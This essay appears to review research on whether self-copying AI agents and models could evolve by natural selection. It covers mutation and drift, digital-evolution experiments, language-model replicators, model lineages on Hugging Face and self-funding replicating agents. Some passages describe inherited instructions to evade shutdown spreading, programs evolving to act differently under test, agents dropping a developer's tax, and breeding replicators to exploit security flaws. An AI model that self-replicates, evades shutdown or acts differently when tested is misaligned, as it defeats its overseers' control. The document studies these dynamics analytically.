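Most copying errors that affect fitness are harmful, so selection should favour lineages that copy more accurately. In *Drift-barrier hypothesis and mutation-rate evolution* (2012), Sung and colleagues argue that drift limits this improvement. Each gain in accuracy prevents fewer harmful mutations than the last, until the advantage is too small for selection to favour. Lynch (2012) puts this threshold at an advantage of 1/(2*Ne), where Ne is the effective population size.

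In a large population of clones, avoiding all harmful errors gives an advantage about equal to the share of copies that would otherwise have one. If *Ne* is 100, selection can therefore do little to lower the rate below one harmful error per 200 copies. If *Ne* is 10,000, selection can lower it to about one per 20,000.

The evidence from organisms broadly fits this. Mutation rates vary about a thousandfold across species and tend to be lower where *Ne* is larger, and *Rapid evolution of mutation rate and spectrum* calls the drift limit the best explanation so far. *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type* finds it less clear that drift explains the differences among mammals, or even among vertebrates. *The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast* describes two other influences that favour a higher mutation rate: useful mutations, and the time and energy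 cells spend correcting errors.

Drift hardly limits how accurately computer files are copied, because programmers have already made copying almost perfect and an agent can check a copy in moments. Drift could limit habits that affect fidelity, such as how carefully an agent edits its memory. The resources that checking uses could also limit these habits. If checking each edit took the resources needed to make 2 percent of an agent's copies but prevented harmful errors in only 1 percent, selection would favour careless agents, however large the population.

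### What agents can pass on

An agent's traits can reach its copies through several channels with very different fidelity.

| Channel | Fidelity | Main sources of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Exact if the agent copies the file | Differences between existing models, and new training |
| Fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) | Exact if the copy receives the resulting weights or adapter, looser if somebody repeats the training | Choice of training data, and chance during training |
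| System prompt (an agent's standing instructions) | Exact if duplicated, variable if a model rewrites it | Edits by people or agents, and errors in summaries |
| Memory files | Exact at the start, then lower as the copy replaces old notes | The experience of parent and copy, including text from outsiders |
| Shared skills (tools or procedures in a common library) | The same for every agent that uses the same version | Additions to the library, and choices about which skills to use |

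Memory can lose its inherited content quickly even without copying errors. If each agent replaces a random half of its notes before making a copy, only about 6 percent of the original notes remain after four generations. A lesson survives longer if agents keep using it and save it again.

If every agent uses the same skill library, an agent's skills resemble its parent's no more than they resemble an unrelated agent's. Even a very useful skill then contributes nothing to heritability, because it doesn't vary. If each lineage keeps its own library, copies can inherit the differences and selection can act on them.

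Inheritance can also come from rules that people impose. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, imagines a law that requires parents to copy the contents of their AI devices to their children's devices. Person and device would then reproduce together, although the device can't reproduce by itself.

Rainey also describes an experiment in which selection acted on groups with poor inheritance. Researchers grew 60 communities of red and green bacteria. Every two days, they chose the 30 with the most equal mix of colours and started two new communities from each, using samples of about 100 cells. A sample that small typically misses an even split by about 5 percentage points, so the new communities often differed from their parents. Green cells grew faster and took over completely when the researchers chose communities at random. But when the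 researchers selected for an even mix, both colours persisted through 35 rounds.

A team of agents might need both fast workers and careful checkers, and the fast workers might copy themselves more often. An operator who copied only well-balanced teams could preserve the mix, even though selection within each team favoured the fast workers.

### How far behaviour follows the inherited part

Two agents with the same files can behave quite differently if one is fixing software and the other is answering complaints. Selection on behaviour is then weaker than one would expect from how faithfully the files are copied, because much of the variation in behaviour comes from the task.

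Heritability also rises the longer an operator watches each agent. Suppose inherited differences account for 5 percent of the variation in how much agents spend on a single job, and the rest depends on the job. If the operator averages each agent's spending over 20 unrelated jobs, most of the variation due to the jobs cancels out, and heritability rises to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.95/20), or about 0.51.

Waiting to average results over 20 jobs doesn't necessarily speed up evolution. Averages vary less than single results, so the response per generation is only about three times as large, not ten, while each generation takes 20 times as many jobs. If copies are easy to make, an operator who selects after every job will change the population faster, despite making many more mistakes.

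Some inherited differences rarely affect behaviour. For example, an agent's inherited instructions for responding to a shutdown notice can affect how many copies it leaves only if it receives a notice. If 1 percent of agents receive one in each generation, and those that evade shutdown leave 50 percent more copies than those that comply, the average advantage of evasion is about 0.5 percent. Instructions to evade shutdown would have a much larger advantage on a platform that often shuts agents down.

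In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the slope of children's scores on their parents' scores was 0.65, but all of its agents faced the same kind of coding test. Agents that do varied work for different customers would probably resemble their parents less.

### Family resemblance among published models

The largest study of resemblance between AI models and their descendants uses data from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected data on 1.86 million models and traced which ones developers had made from which others. They then compared the models' documentation and metadata, such as licence, languages and intended task.

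Related models were much more alike than random pairs. But models fine-tuned from the same parent were, on average, more similar to each other than to that parent. Random copying errors would produce the opposite pattern, because if every child has ten random changes, it differs from its parent in about ten places but from a sibling, which has ten changes of its own, in about 20. Siblings can be closer to each other only if they tend to change in the same way, for example because many developers take a multilingual model and train it for English.

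The licence changed in 15 percent of 320,065 parent–child model pairs, and the intended task changed in 23 percent. If such changes were independent and never reversed, 52 percent of lineages would still have the original licence after four generations, and 35 percent would have the original task. Licences tended to change from restrictive to permissive, sometimes in apparent violation of the original terms. A single ranking of the most common licences accounts for the direction of 84 percent of the changes. Model descriptions shrank by about half from parent to child.

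These changes belong in the transmission term of the Price equation because they happen between parent and child. Permissive licences could become more common this way even if every model left the same number of descendants.

The figures are weak evidence of how faithfully models inherit dispositions such as honesty, because Laufer and colleagues compared labels and descriptions, not weights or behaviour. A developer can change a model's licence and its honesty independently.

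### Measuring heritability in agents

Anyone with access to a population of agents could measure heritability directly by plotting each copy's behaviour against its parent's and fitting a straight line. The slope is:

*b* = Cov(parent, copy) / Var(parent)

In organisms with two parents, the slope of offspring on one parent is half the narrow-sense heritability, because each parent supplies half the genes. A clone inherits its parent's whole genotype, so the slope for clones estimates broad-sense heritability.

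Changes that affect all copies equally don't alter the slope of copies' traits against their parents' traits. Heritability could therefore be high even if parents and copies differed as much as Laufer and colleagues found.

Shared circumstances are a more serious problem. If a copy takes over some of its parent's customers, the two may spend similar amounts because those customers want similar work. The operator can avoid this by assigning jobs at random. Copying a random sample of agents, instead of only the successful ones, also helps because the slope is hard to estimate when the parents have similar scores.

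A weaker resemblance takes more pairs to detect. If the trait varies equally among parents and copies, the standard error of the slope is about √((1 − *b*²)/*n*) for *n* independent pairs. With 100 pairs, an operator could estimate a heritability of 0.5 to within about 0.17. Telling a heritability of 0.05 from zero would take about 1,600 pairs.

The operator can use the same method to find out which channel carries a trait, by giving some copies their parent's instructions and an empty memory, and others their parent's memory and standard instructions. Suppose the slope for reckless spending is 0.5 when copies inherit both, 0.4 when they inherit only the instructions and 0.1 when they inherit only the memory. Reinstalling standard instructions in every copy would remove about four-fifths of the next generation's response to selection, while wiping every memory would remove about a fifth.

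## What experiments with self-copying programs and networks found

Researchers have watched self-copying programs evolve since about 1990. The programs are far simpler than AI agents, but researchers can record every birth, death and mutation, so they can test directly how population size, generation time and heritability affect selection.

### From Tierra to networks that copy themselves

*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, a simulated computer with room for 60,000 instructions. Ray started with one hand-written program of 80 instructions that only copied itself. Once it had about 375 descendants, the system began deleting old and faulty programs to make room. The simulator introduced mutations by flipping one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, or roughly one error in every 12 to 31 copies. It also flipped other bits at a lower background rate.

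Ray measured time in instructions, not generations. Copying one program takes about 800 instructions, so a full population reproduces once every 300,000 instructions or so. Parasites appeared within a few million instructions, or about ten generations. One kind began with a single flipped bit, which made a program miscalculate its own length and leave the copying code out of its offspring. The offspring reproduced by running their neighbours' copying code. Immune programs evolved later, as did programs that hijacked the parasites. That single-bit change supports the objection to Yudkowsky that a harmful change may only need to break something.

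Complex abilities take longer to evolve. Avida, a later platform, gives programs extra running time for doing logical operations. *The effects of low-impact mutations in digital organisms* describes a standard run as having up to 3,600 programs, lasting about 10,000 generations and introducing 0.85 mutations per copy. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) reported on 50 populations that evolved for many thousands of generations. The hardest rewarded operation was to compare two 32-bit strings and mark where they agree, and 23 populations evolved it. They built it from simpler operations that also earned rewards. In one population, the operation needed 35 of the program's 60 instructions, and the mutation just before the one that completed it had cut reproduction by more than half.

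In *Different Evolutionary Paths to Complexity for Small and Large Populations*, LaBar and Adami (2016) used Avida to test the effect of population size. They ran 100 populations of each size, from ten programs to 10,000, for 250,000 generations. In populations of fewer than 100, many of the added instructions that spread to every member were slightly harmful. In larger populations, typically no slightly harmful additions spread to every member, and in the largest, the additions that did were mostly useful. This matches the theory of drift, which predicts that if *Ne* equals *N*, drift can override a disadvantage of up to about 5 percent among ten programs, but only about 0.5 percent among 100.

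Forty-seven of the ten-member populations died out after harmful mutations accumulated in their growing genomes. The survivors evolved a median of four abilities, compared with one in populations of 10,000, because their longer genomes had more instructions for later mutations to alter. A small population can therefore change a great deal, but at a high risk of extinction.

In *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?*, John (2026) reports a similar effect of scale among small neural networks that had to find food and water in a simulated world. The simulator mutated each newborn's network, and the runs lasted for millions of time steps. Early accidents often wiped out useful behaviours in small worlds, while large worlds, with tens of thousands of agents, were more stable.

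In all the experiments above, the simulator sets the rate of copying errors. In *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics* (Shvartzman and Ram, 2024), the errors depend on the organisms themselves. Each organism is a string of 100 bits, which a separate decoder turns into the code for a neural network. The network learns to recognise handwritten digits and to copy strings of bits. Its accuracy on the digits determines its expected number of offspring, and its mistakes in copying its own string are the mutations. Offspring inherit the string but not the trained weights.

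Shvartzman and Ram ran 1,000 networks for 6,000 generations, which took about 73 days at 17.5 minutes per generation. Twenty-four mutations reached fixation. Eight of them didn't change the network's code and probably hitchhiked, meaning they spread because they were inherited along with a useful mutation. Another spread even though its carriers were 1.2 percent less fit than average when it appeared. According to the fixation formula, such a mutation has about a one-in-a-trillion chance of fixation among 1,000 independent individuals, so it probably hitchhiked too.

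The networks' copying errors also fell 175-fold, from about seven per copy to 0.04, partly because some mutations shifted training effort from digits to copying. But errors more than doubled when Shvartzman and Ram showed the networks random images instead of digits. Copying fidelity measured under familiar conditions may therefore overestimate fidelity under unfamiliar ones.

### Self-copying from random bytes

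Copying can also arise without a designed ancestor. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) started with 524,288 random programs of 32 bytes each and ran them for a million rounds. In each round, every program had a 1 in 64 chance of having one byte replaced at random. The system also joined programs in pairs, ran the combined code, and replaced the originals with the two halves of the result. The system never copied programs, so a program could spread only if its own code overwrote its partner.

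Self-copying programs emerged consistently. The first ones used all 32 bytes for copying. Later ones needed only a few bytes, as few as four in one version, and became dominant. A random change to one byte always hits the copying code of a 32-byte copier, but has a one-in-eight chance of hitting that of a four-byte copier. The compact programs therefore tolerated more errors, and had room for other code.

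Cicala and colleagues gave a population of 524,288 programs mathematical problems to solve. They divided the programs into 32 groups, each with a different problem, and a correct answer raised a program's chance of running with a partner from 30 percent to as much as 100 percent. Groups that drew 5 percent of their partners from the whole population solved many of the harder problems. When the whole population worked on the same problem, which put 32 times as many programs on it, it could solve at most 15 of the simplest problems. Exchange between groups working on different problems therefore helped more than putting more programs on each problem. Faithful inheritance also helped, since a version with built-in, exact copying solved more of the hard problems.

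Selection can make programs behave differently under test, which bears on the dispute over whether AI systems could evolve to look obedient. Cicala and colleagues penalised programs that took many steps to answer during tests. In a minority of runs, programs evolved to stop early during tests but not when paired with a partner, by reading a value that was usually above zero in tests and always zero otherwise. These programs were 32 bytes long and couldn't have had a motive to deceive anyone.

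### A language model that writes the program for its offspring

Hintze extended this line of research to language models. The experiments ran in an environment called the box, which provides a computer but never copies or edits an organism. In the main design, one generation works as follows:

1. The box prompts a model with the phrase "Let there be life!", and the model writes out a text, its genome.
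2. The box runs the text as a Python program in an empty folder. The program builds a new network and trains it.
3. The training data is the genome itself, so the new model learns to write the same text in response to the same prompt.
4. The box prompts the new model, and the text it writes is the genome of the next generation.

The genome is therefore both a set of instructions and a text to copy, as in the scheme the mathematician John von Neumann proposed for self-reproducing machines. The model produces one byte at a time, drawing each at random from its own probabilities. If it has memorised the genome imperfectly, it sometimes writes a wrong byte, and these errors are the mutations. The box prevents offspring from accessing their parent's files, so they can't copy its weights directly.

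The language model Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the first genome, which was 1,791 bytes long and built a network with 1.2 million parameters. Over three generations, 14, 15 and 14 out of 20 offspring were exact copies. That is about two errors per 10,000 bytes, and every error was fatal. One changed the name under which the new model saved itself, so the box couldn't find it. Hintze then added comments, which Python ignores. An error in a comment did no harm, and all 20 of the mutant's offspring inherited it.

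Writing such a genome takes a capable model. Given a description of the box, five of nine leading models from companies such as OpenAI and Google succeeded. Two of seven open-weight models with 14 to 32 billion parameters also succeeded, and the smaller of those two had 27 billion. None of the 18 models that Hintze ran locally succeeded.

Hintze's experiments differed in size, length and source of mutation.

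| Experiment | Population | Generations | Source of mutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal computing budgets | 100 | 16 | The model's slips in writing its genome |
| Selection for speed alone | 100 | 18 | The same slips |
| Single lineages with extra content | 1, chosen from 2 or 20 offspring | 107 to 300 | The same slips, plus deliberate noise in one lineage |
| Direct inheritance of weights | 100, in each of 400 populations | Up to 5,000 | Random changes to the weights, made by the organism's own program |
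| Teaching a real language model | 1 | 1 | Slips in the genome, and knowledge the offspring fails to learn |

### Two sweeps and an extinction

The first genome copied itself too well to leave much room for improvement, so Hintze started the population of 100 from a deliberately poor one. It contained 48 lines for settings such as the network's size and learning speed. A wrong byte in one of these lines changed a setting slightly instead of breaking the program. Only about 5.5 percent of this ancestor's offspring were exact copies.

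Every organism was limited to 40 trillion computing operations. The ancestor used 15.6 trillion for its own training, and each offspring took one trillion, so it could have 24. The box pooled everyone's offspring and drew 100 at random for the next generation. At a 5.5 percent success rate, the ancestor's 24 offspring included an average of 1.3 exact copies, barely more than the average of one that a lineage needs to persist. In the first three generations after the ancestor's, only 7 to 12 of the 100 organisms worked.

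By generation 16, the share of exact copies had risen to 92 percent. Two mutations were responsible. Each deleted a line break, which disabled two settings. The first widened the network, and its first carrier made 12 exact copies among 21 offspring, compared with 2 among 24 for the ancestor. The second made the network learn faster, and its first carrier made 21 exact copies among 25 offspring. All 88 working organisms in the last generation carried both mutations.

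Since so few organisms could reproduce, the effective population size was only about ten when the mutations appeared. The first mutant, however, left about six times as many exact copies as the ancestor, so *s* was about 5 and *Ne* × *s* about 50. The second left 75 percent more than the first, so *Ne* × *s* was about 7. Selection can evidently work with ten parents when advantages are this large. Hintze reports only one such population, and a computer failure destroyed the offspring of 39 of the 100 founders, so a repeat could have gone differently.

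In an earlier run from the same ancestor, Hintze selected parents only for how little computing their training used. A mutation then destroyed one organism's settings, so it hardly trained its network and used extremely little computing. In generation 17, this mutant therefore filled 99 of the 100 places for parents. Its offspring couldn't replicate, and the population died out in generation 18.

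With equal budgets, the same mutant would have left no working offspring and disappeared. The extinction was therefore a mistake of artificial selection, like the Darwin Gödel Machine's reward for agents that appeared to stop inventing results. Natural selection has other dangers, but it doesn't favour organisms whose offspring can't reproduce.

### A lineage that learned a game while the rest drifted

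Hintze also followed single lineages that carried extra content alongside their copying code. At each step, the best of a few offspring continued the lineage, and the parent always disappeared.

One lineage carried a table of 64 letters that controlled the player in a simple game. The player has to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. It has a blind spot between its sensors, so it must remember what it has seen. The ancestor handled 47.5 percent of 80 test blocks correctly, about as many as a random table would. After eight steps, the lineage had scored above 77.5 percent, the best possible score without memory. At step 107, after 75 minutes on one graphics processor, it made no mistakes.

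This speed is within the limit on how much information selection can supply. Each letter has 12 possible values, so specifying one particular table takes 229 bits. Choosing the best of 20 offspring supplies at most 4.3 bits per step, or about 460 bits in 107 steps.

The lineage could improve so quickly because most of its variation was in the table. Its training program deliberately scrambled some of the table's 64 letters, so each offspring differed from its parent in about four of them. Outside the table, an average of 16 out of 20 offspring were exact copies. An ordinary program that mutated the same table improved about as fast, so the language model did not speed up the improvement.

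Everything that selection did not act on drifted. A second lineage carried 100 facts, such as the capital of France, and at first answered questions about all of them correctly. Selection favoured only copying the whole genome accurately and with little computing. After 300 steps, 26 of the facts had changed, and the lineage answered 84 of the 100 questions. Mutations also damaged the game-playing lineage's own machinery. An early one doubled the computing that each copy needed, and a late one left the lineage unable to write three of the table's 12 letters.

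Only one organism survived each step, and this small population size probably explains why the mutation that doubled the use of computing power persisted. A large population competing for computing power would have removed it. But population size doesn't affect how fast neutral changes accumulate, so if the facts made no difference to copying, they would have decayed about as fast among 10,000 competing organisms.

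A third lineage carried a short story by Ambrose Bierce, which lost about 40 percent of its length. Hintze attributes this to drift, but selection may have contributed, because a shorter genome takes less computing to copy and the amount of computing affected fitness. The lineage cut the computing needed for a copy more than 20,000-fold. In the process it lost its attention layer, which lets language models relate distant words to each other. Reproducing a fixed text doesn't require attention, so selection for copying with less computing favoured a simpler model.

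### When the weights are the genome

Retraining a model in every generation takes a lot of computation. Another design avoids this by having offspring inherit their parent's weights directly. The model still writes out a program, but the program only loads the parent's weights, makes random changes and saves the result as the offspring. Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates, from about one changed weight per copy to one in every 31 copies. Each model's output also included a table for the block game, and each additional block the table handled correctly raised the organism's expected number of offspring by 20 percent.

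With an advantage of 20 percent and 100 organisms, *Ne* × *s* could be as high as 20, so the populations should have been large enough for selection to act. Yet average accuracy rose only from 50 percent to between 57 and 60 percent, and then stalled. Progress was limited because the mutations couldn't target the table. Copying code made up 70 percent of the text, and most mutations that changed the text damaged that code. At the highest mutation rate, most populations accumulated faults until they died out.

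Twelve of the populations at that rate survived because they stopped mutating. In each, the same two stray characters turned the rest of the instruction that changes the weights into a comment, which Python ignores, so offspring were exact copies of their parents from then on. Such a lineage never produces broken offspring, so it outcompetes lineages that do, even though it can no longer improve. Hintze tried to prevent this in 80 further populations by giving exact copies a fitness of zero, and all of them died out.

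Years earlier, experiments in Avida had also shown selection favoring short-term fitness over long-term adaptation. Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008) found in *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation* that populations adapted best over about 15,000 generations with 4.6 mutations per copy. When the rate could evolve, it fell to a small fraction of that, and the populations ended up much less fit. In all 50 direct contests, programs that never mutated eliminated otherwise identical programs with the best long-term rate within 40 generations.

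Lineages don't always stop mutating. In simpler Avida worlds, where programs could improve without first getting much worse, mutation rates evolved to nearly the best value. Whether a lineage stops mutating therefore depends on how long it has to wait for the next useful mutation. When AI agents copy their weight files exactly, their weights already don't mutate, though their instructions and memories can still vary.

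### Teaching a real language model's offspring

The models in these experiments had at most about 1.2 million parameters and stored little besides their own genomes, but Hintze's last experiment used Qwen3-0.6B, a real language model with 600 million parameters. It had been trained on about 36 trillion tokens, far more than any genome could contain, so an offspring had to learn from its parent rather than from a genome.

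Hintze first trained the parent to write a suitable genome. The genome's program draws a large sample of text from the parent and builds an offspring network with random weights. It then trains the offspring to predict each next token with the same probabilities as the parent, and occasionally trains it on the genome as well.

After about a billion tokens of training, most of the genomes the offspring wrote worked, and many were exact copies. The offspring did less well at matching its parent's performance on seven standard tests. After two billion tokens, its margin over chance was about a third of its parent's. For example, if a parent scored 55 percent on a test where guessing scores 25 percent, an offspring with a third of that margin would score 35 percent.

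Producing this offspring took about two days on an H200, a data-centre chip that costs $100 to $200 to rent for that long, or three days on a high-end consumer graphics card. Hintze estimates that a better copy, trained on ten billion tokens, would take 10 to 16 days, and that 100 such copies would take one consumer card about four and a half years. More training might not close the gap in ability, because the curve that fits best levels off at 41 percent of the parent's margin, although a straight line fits the data about equally well.

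At this level of fidelity, inheritance is a bigger obstacle than speed. If every generation kept a third of its parent's margin, about 1 percent would remain after four generations. To prevent a decline, the parents selected in every generation would need three times the average margin.

If a generation takes two or three days, 36 to 55 generations fit into 3.6 months, the current doubling time of METR's time horizons. That is long enough for a variant that makes twice as many copies of itself to sweep through a population of 10,000 models, but much too short for one with a 10 percent advantage. At the rental price Hintze gives, each generation of 10,000 would cost between $1 million and $2 million.

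The smallest model that wrote a working genome unaided was 45 times as large as Qwen3-0.6B. If training time grew in proportion to size, teaching its offspring from two billion tokens would take about three months on a single H200, assuming the chip could hold the model. For now, the models that need little compute to reproduce by teaching can't write their own genomes unaided.

### From small models to capable agents

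Selection worked among these organisms when advantages were very large, and Hintze's population had a lot of room to improve because its ancestor was deliberately designed to perform poorly. An agent that already copies its files perfectly can't gain anything from better copying. Its advantages would have to come from something else, such as earning more money or avoiding deletion, neither of which was possible for the organisms in Hintze's experiments. The box gave each organism a computer, ran its code and handled its training, so generation times in the box leave out the time needed to find and pay for hardware.

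The environments in these experiments were also fixed, whereas AI agents would face new models and security patches. Shvartzman and Ram's networks recognised the same kind of digits for 73 days, about two-thirds of the time METR's time horizons now take to double. Hintze's rules stayed the same within each run, and nobody tried to stop the organisms from spreading.

For these reasons, the successes are weak evidence that capable agents would evolve. The failures are equally weak evidence against it, because Hintze's models could not detect a broken offspring. A capable agent could test a copy before launching it, restore a damaged file from a backup, or edit one part of its instructions without changing the rest. Many of the fatal errors were also specific to code, which tolerates far fewer mistakes than instructions in ordinary language.

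Hintze also did not test the method that may matter most for large models, in which an agent copies its weights exactly and then trains the copy on a collection of texts that it inherits and alters. This would avoid most of the loss of ability that teaching causes while still providing variation. Researchers have built parts of such a system, including models that write their own training data, but Hintze knows of no system in which the collection of texts is inherited, altered and subject to selection. Hintze would call the result Lamarckian self-modification rather than Darwinian evolution.

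The experiments are more direct evidence about small replicators. Hintze warns that somebody could already breed one to exploit a security weakness instead of catching blocks. The game-playing lineage needed only 107 steps and little more than an hour, so a breeder would not need a large population or much time. But to spread outside the laboratory, such a program would have to find computers that, like the box in the experiment, run its code, train its offspring and prompt them to write the next genome.

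## Three populations of AI agents worked through with numbers

The three populations are the models that companies release, the files that developers copy and adapt from open repositories, and agents that pay for their own servers, which a few programmers are trying to build. The same three conditions for selection apply to each. *Ne* × *s* should be at least about 5, a sweep has to finish before the environment changes, and (1 + *s*) times the share of copies that keep the trait must be more than 1.

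No one has measured *s* well for any of these populations. We assume it is between 10 and 100 percent, which is high, since most differences between agents probably affect copying far less.

METR's time horizons, which double every 3.6 months, can again be used to measure how fast the environment changes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the doubling time at roughly four months. It reports that in March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take people about four minutes. A year later Claude Sonnet 3.7 could complete tasks that take an hour and a half, and a year after that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete 12-hour tasks.

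### Models released by AI companies

For traits in the weights, the individuals to count are model lines, such as Claude or GPT. Suppose there are 20 lines whose owners decide separately what comes next. Because companies imitate the most successful lines, the traits of a few lines spread more widely, and the effective population size (*Ne*) might be about 10. Air and colleagues list release dates three to six months apart within each family, which gives about three generations a year.

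With an advantage of 10 percent, *Ne* × *s* is only 1, and a sweep would take about 21 years. With an advantage of 100 percent, *Ne* × *s* is 10, and a sweep would take 2.9 years, so the advantage would still have to last through nearly ten doublings of time horizons. The speed condition fails first because the environment changes in less than one generation.

These figures probably still overstate what selection can do. A company normally replaces a model with one successor of its own, so good and mediocre models leave the same number of successors. Selection acts only when a company drops a line, starts a second one or borrows from a rival. Suppose two of the 20 lines end in one generation and imitations of rivals replace them. If half the lines had a certain trait, its share can rise from 50 to at most 60 percent, and only if both lines that ended lacked the trait and both replacements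 have it.

Traits are also inherited unreliably, because developers deliberately change a lot between releases. If 70 percent of successors kept a trait, a 10 percent advantage would not be enough to maintain it (1.1 × 0.7 = 0.77, below 1), but a 100 percent advantage would (2 × 0.7 = 1.4, above 1). Boudry and Friederich stress that developers and their customers do the selecting. Selection would take years, and the trait most likely to be favored for that long is one that customers reward release after release, such as flattery.

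### Fine-tuned models and skills in open repositories

There are far more models in open repositories. *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains* (2024) reports 631,866 models on Hugging Face in April 2024. By July 2025 there were about 1.86 million, which means the number doubled about every ten months. If growth has continued at that pace, there are now around six million.

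Most of these models have few descendants or none. Laufer and colleagues describe the family of IBM's Granite 3.1, which had 147 members in five generations. The original model had 18 children, 13 of which were quantised versions (compressed copies that need less memory). Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, had children, and one had many more descendants than the other.

We can estimate *Ne* from their counts. They found 191,072 links between a model and a fine-tuned version of it, and about 120 million pairs of fine-tuned models with the same parent. Since 191,072 models form about 18 billion pairs, two models picked at random share a parent about 0.66 percent of the time, or once in 152. An idealised population with 152 members would give the same chance, so *Ne* is about 150, less than a thousandth of the number of fine-tuned models.

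The estimate pools several years of releases. Developers concentrate on the models that are popular at the time, so the figure for a single generation is probably lower. The estimate also leaves out adapters, merges and quantised copies, because Laufer and colleagues excluded them when they counted these family links.

Chance could therefore matter a good deal in a repository of millions of models. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) uses the same collection of models and 3.02 million recorded links of all kinds. It finds that founder effects play a role in the spread of models that handle both images and text. In a founder effect, the traits of the few individuals that started a lineage become common in it, whether or not they were useful. A base model with thousands of children can make any of its quirks common in this way.

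The lineages are also short. Of the fine-tuned models, 21 percent had a recorded grandparent and 6 percent a great-grandparent. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7 percent of downloads go to models derived in two or more rounds. Cumulative selection needs many generations, but most of the activity here is in the first one or two.

There is some evidence that related models in these families have similar abilities. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) concludes that a model's lineage helps predict its performance. One of its experiments used 143 models from the Qwen 2.5-7B family, some of which had far more family connections than others. Descriptive traits are less stable. In Laufer and colleagues' data, 85 percent of children kept their parent's licence and 77 percent kept its task. At those rates, a 10 percent advantage would not maintain either trait unless other models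 regained it (1.1 × 0.85 = 0.94), but a 100 percent advantage would.

Suppose there are four generations a year, which allows three months for someone to find a model, adapt it and attract imitators. The population is large enough, because *Ne* × *s* is between 15 and 150. Speed is again the first condition to fail, because a sweep through 190,000 models would take between 8.8 and 64 years, and only 1.2 generations fit into 3.6 months.

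Agent instructions and skills may behave differently from models, because people can pass on a text file without training anything. Every figure for them has to be assumed. If people copied and revised these files ten times as often as they do models, there would be 40 generations a year.

### Agents that pay for their own computing

Self-funding agents would come closest to the ecosystem scenario. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes how one could work. The agent would earn money, hold it in a cryptocurrency wallet that it controls, pay for its language model and servers, and keep a reserve. Once its savings exceeded a "replication budget", it would rent another server and install a copy of itself.

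One proposed arrangement gives each copy a private wallet and a second one that it shares with the developer, as a kind of tax. Suppose a copy costs $300, an agent saves $50 a day, and the tax takes a fifth of that. A taxed agent then needs 7.5 days to afford a copy, while one that has lost the instruction to pay needs six. If each agent starts a copy whenever it can, the untaxed lineage grows by about 19 percent relative to the taxed one in 7.5 days. Advantages within the assumed range are therefore easy to imagine, and in this case selection would erode the developer's income.

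Several projects have tried to build such agents, but no published account yet shows a population of AI agents that has supported itself over many generations.

The attempt with the best-documented lineages is Spore.fun, which the Phala Network team launched in December 2024. In *Spore in the Wild*, Hu and Rong (2025) followed the project's agents for four months. Each agent issued a cryptocurrency token, promoted it on the social network X, and paid for its computing from the proceeds. An agent whose token reached a market value of $500,000 could have offspring, which inherited its settings with random changes. An agent that missed this target by a deadline, such as 14 days, was supposed to destroy itself.

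The original agent had two children, and the next three generations had six, four and one agents. By May 18, 2025, only the original was still alive, with about $114,000 in its wallet. If we count the original as the first of five generations, the harmonic mean of their sizes, which gives most weight to the smallest generations, is 1.7. With an effective population that small, chance would largely determine the fate of even a variant with a 100 percent advantage.

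Much of what decided the agents' fate had little to do with their inherited settings. Speculators invested heavily in the first two children almost immediately. Traders' bots, known as snipers, bought up new tokens the moment they appeared and left none for other buyers. The developers had to patch the launch procedure twice to protect later generations from them. X could suspend the accounts, and the developers had a kill switch.

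The experiment did show that agents with identical code can come to behave differently within about two weeks. After separate conversations, the child called Adam rejected a proposal to let people contribute to its offspring's design, while its sibling Eve welcomed it. Hu and Rong attribute the difference to the agents' memories. Users also got an agent to repeat an insult by sending it the phrase many times. If an operator let copies inherit such memories, outsiders could introduce mutations.

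A later project, Conway's Automaton, has the tagline "If it cannot pay, it stops existing", according to COAI Research's *Position*. TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026) summarises a February interview in which the project's founder said that thousands of agents were already running and that some used up $1,000 of server credit within minutes. These figures cover how many agents run and how fast they spend, but the important figure for natural selection would be how many earn enough to replace themselves.

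Two smaller examples suggest that earning is hard. Samiopenlife's *79 days, $2,370 spent, $50 earned*, a blog that an AI agent writes about its own finances, reports that all five of the agent's ways of earning money failed within 40 days. Its income covered about 2 percent of its $30 daily costs. Build or Die's *The Graveyard* lists 66 agents that have stopped, most because their deposit ran out and some because their users ended them. These agents produced no offspring, so their deaths only culled the population and no trait could spread by descent.

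### A fleet of servers with one heritable trait

Dogariu and Pouwelse (2026) got further with ordinary software in *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money*. Each node in their system is a rented server that shares freely licensed videos and holds a Bitcoin wallet. Every 12 hours it can extend its lease, start a child node or, if it is about to run out of money, send what is left to the richest node it has a record of. They ran the real code on replicas of the Bitcoin network and the server market.

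The fleet grew to 33 nodes on a single payment of €10,000 before the money ran out on day 153. With simulated income, between 40 and 80 nodes were alive over 510 days, with 268 births and 190 deaths. If the fleet averaged 60 nodes, it replaced itself three or four times, so a generation lasted roughly four to five months.

The nodes differ in one heritable trait, caution, which determines how many days of rent a node must have left after paying for a child. The first node has a caution of 0.5 and must keep 90 days, while a node at the lowest setting, 0.35, must keep only 81. Selection favoured incautious nodes overall because they reproduced faster when money was plentiful. Cautious lineages didn't survive better when income stopped, contrary to what Dogariu and Pouwelse expected.

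A single run of this size would be weak evidence for that conclusion. Over four generations, an advantage of 10 percent would raise a variant from 50 to about 59 percent of the fleet, while drift among 60 nodes would typically move it about 13 points up or down.

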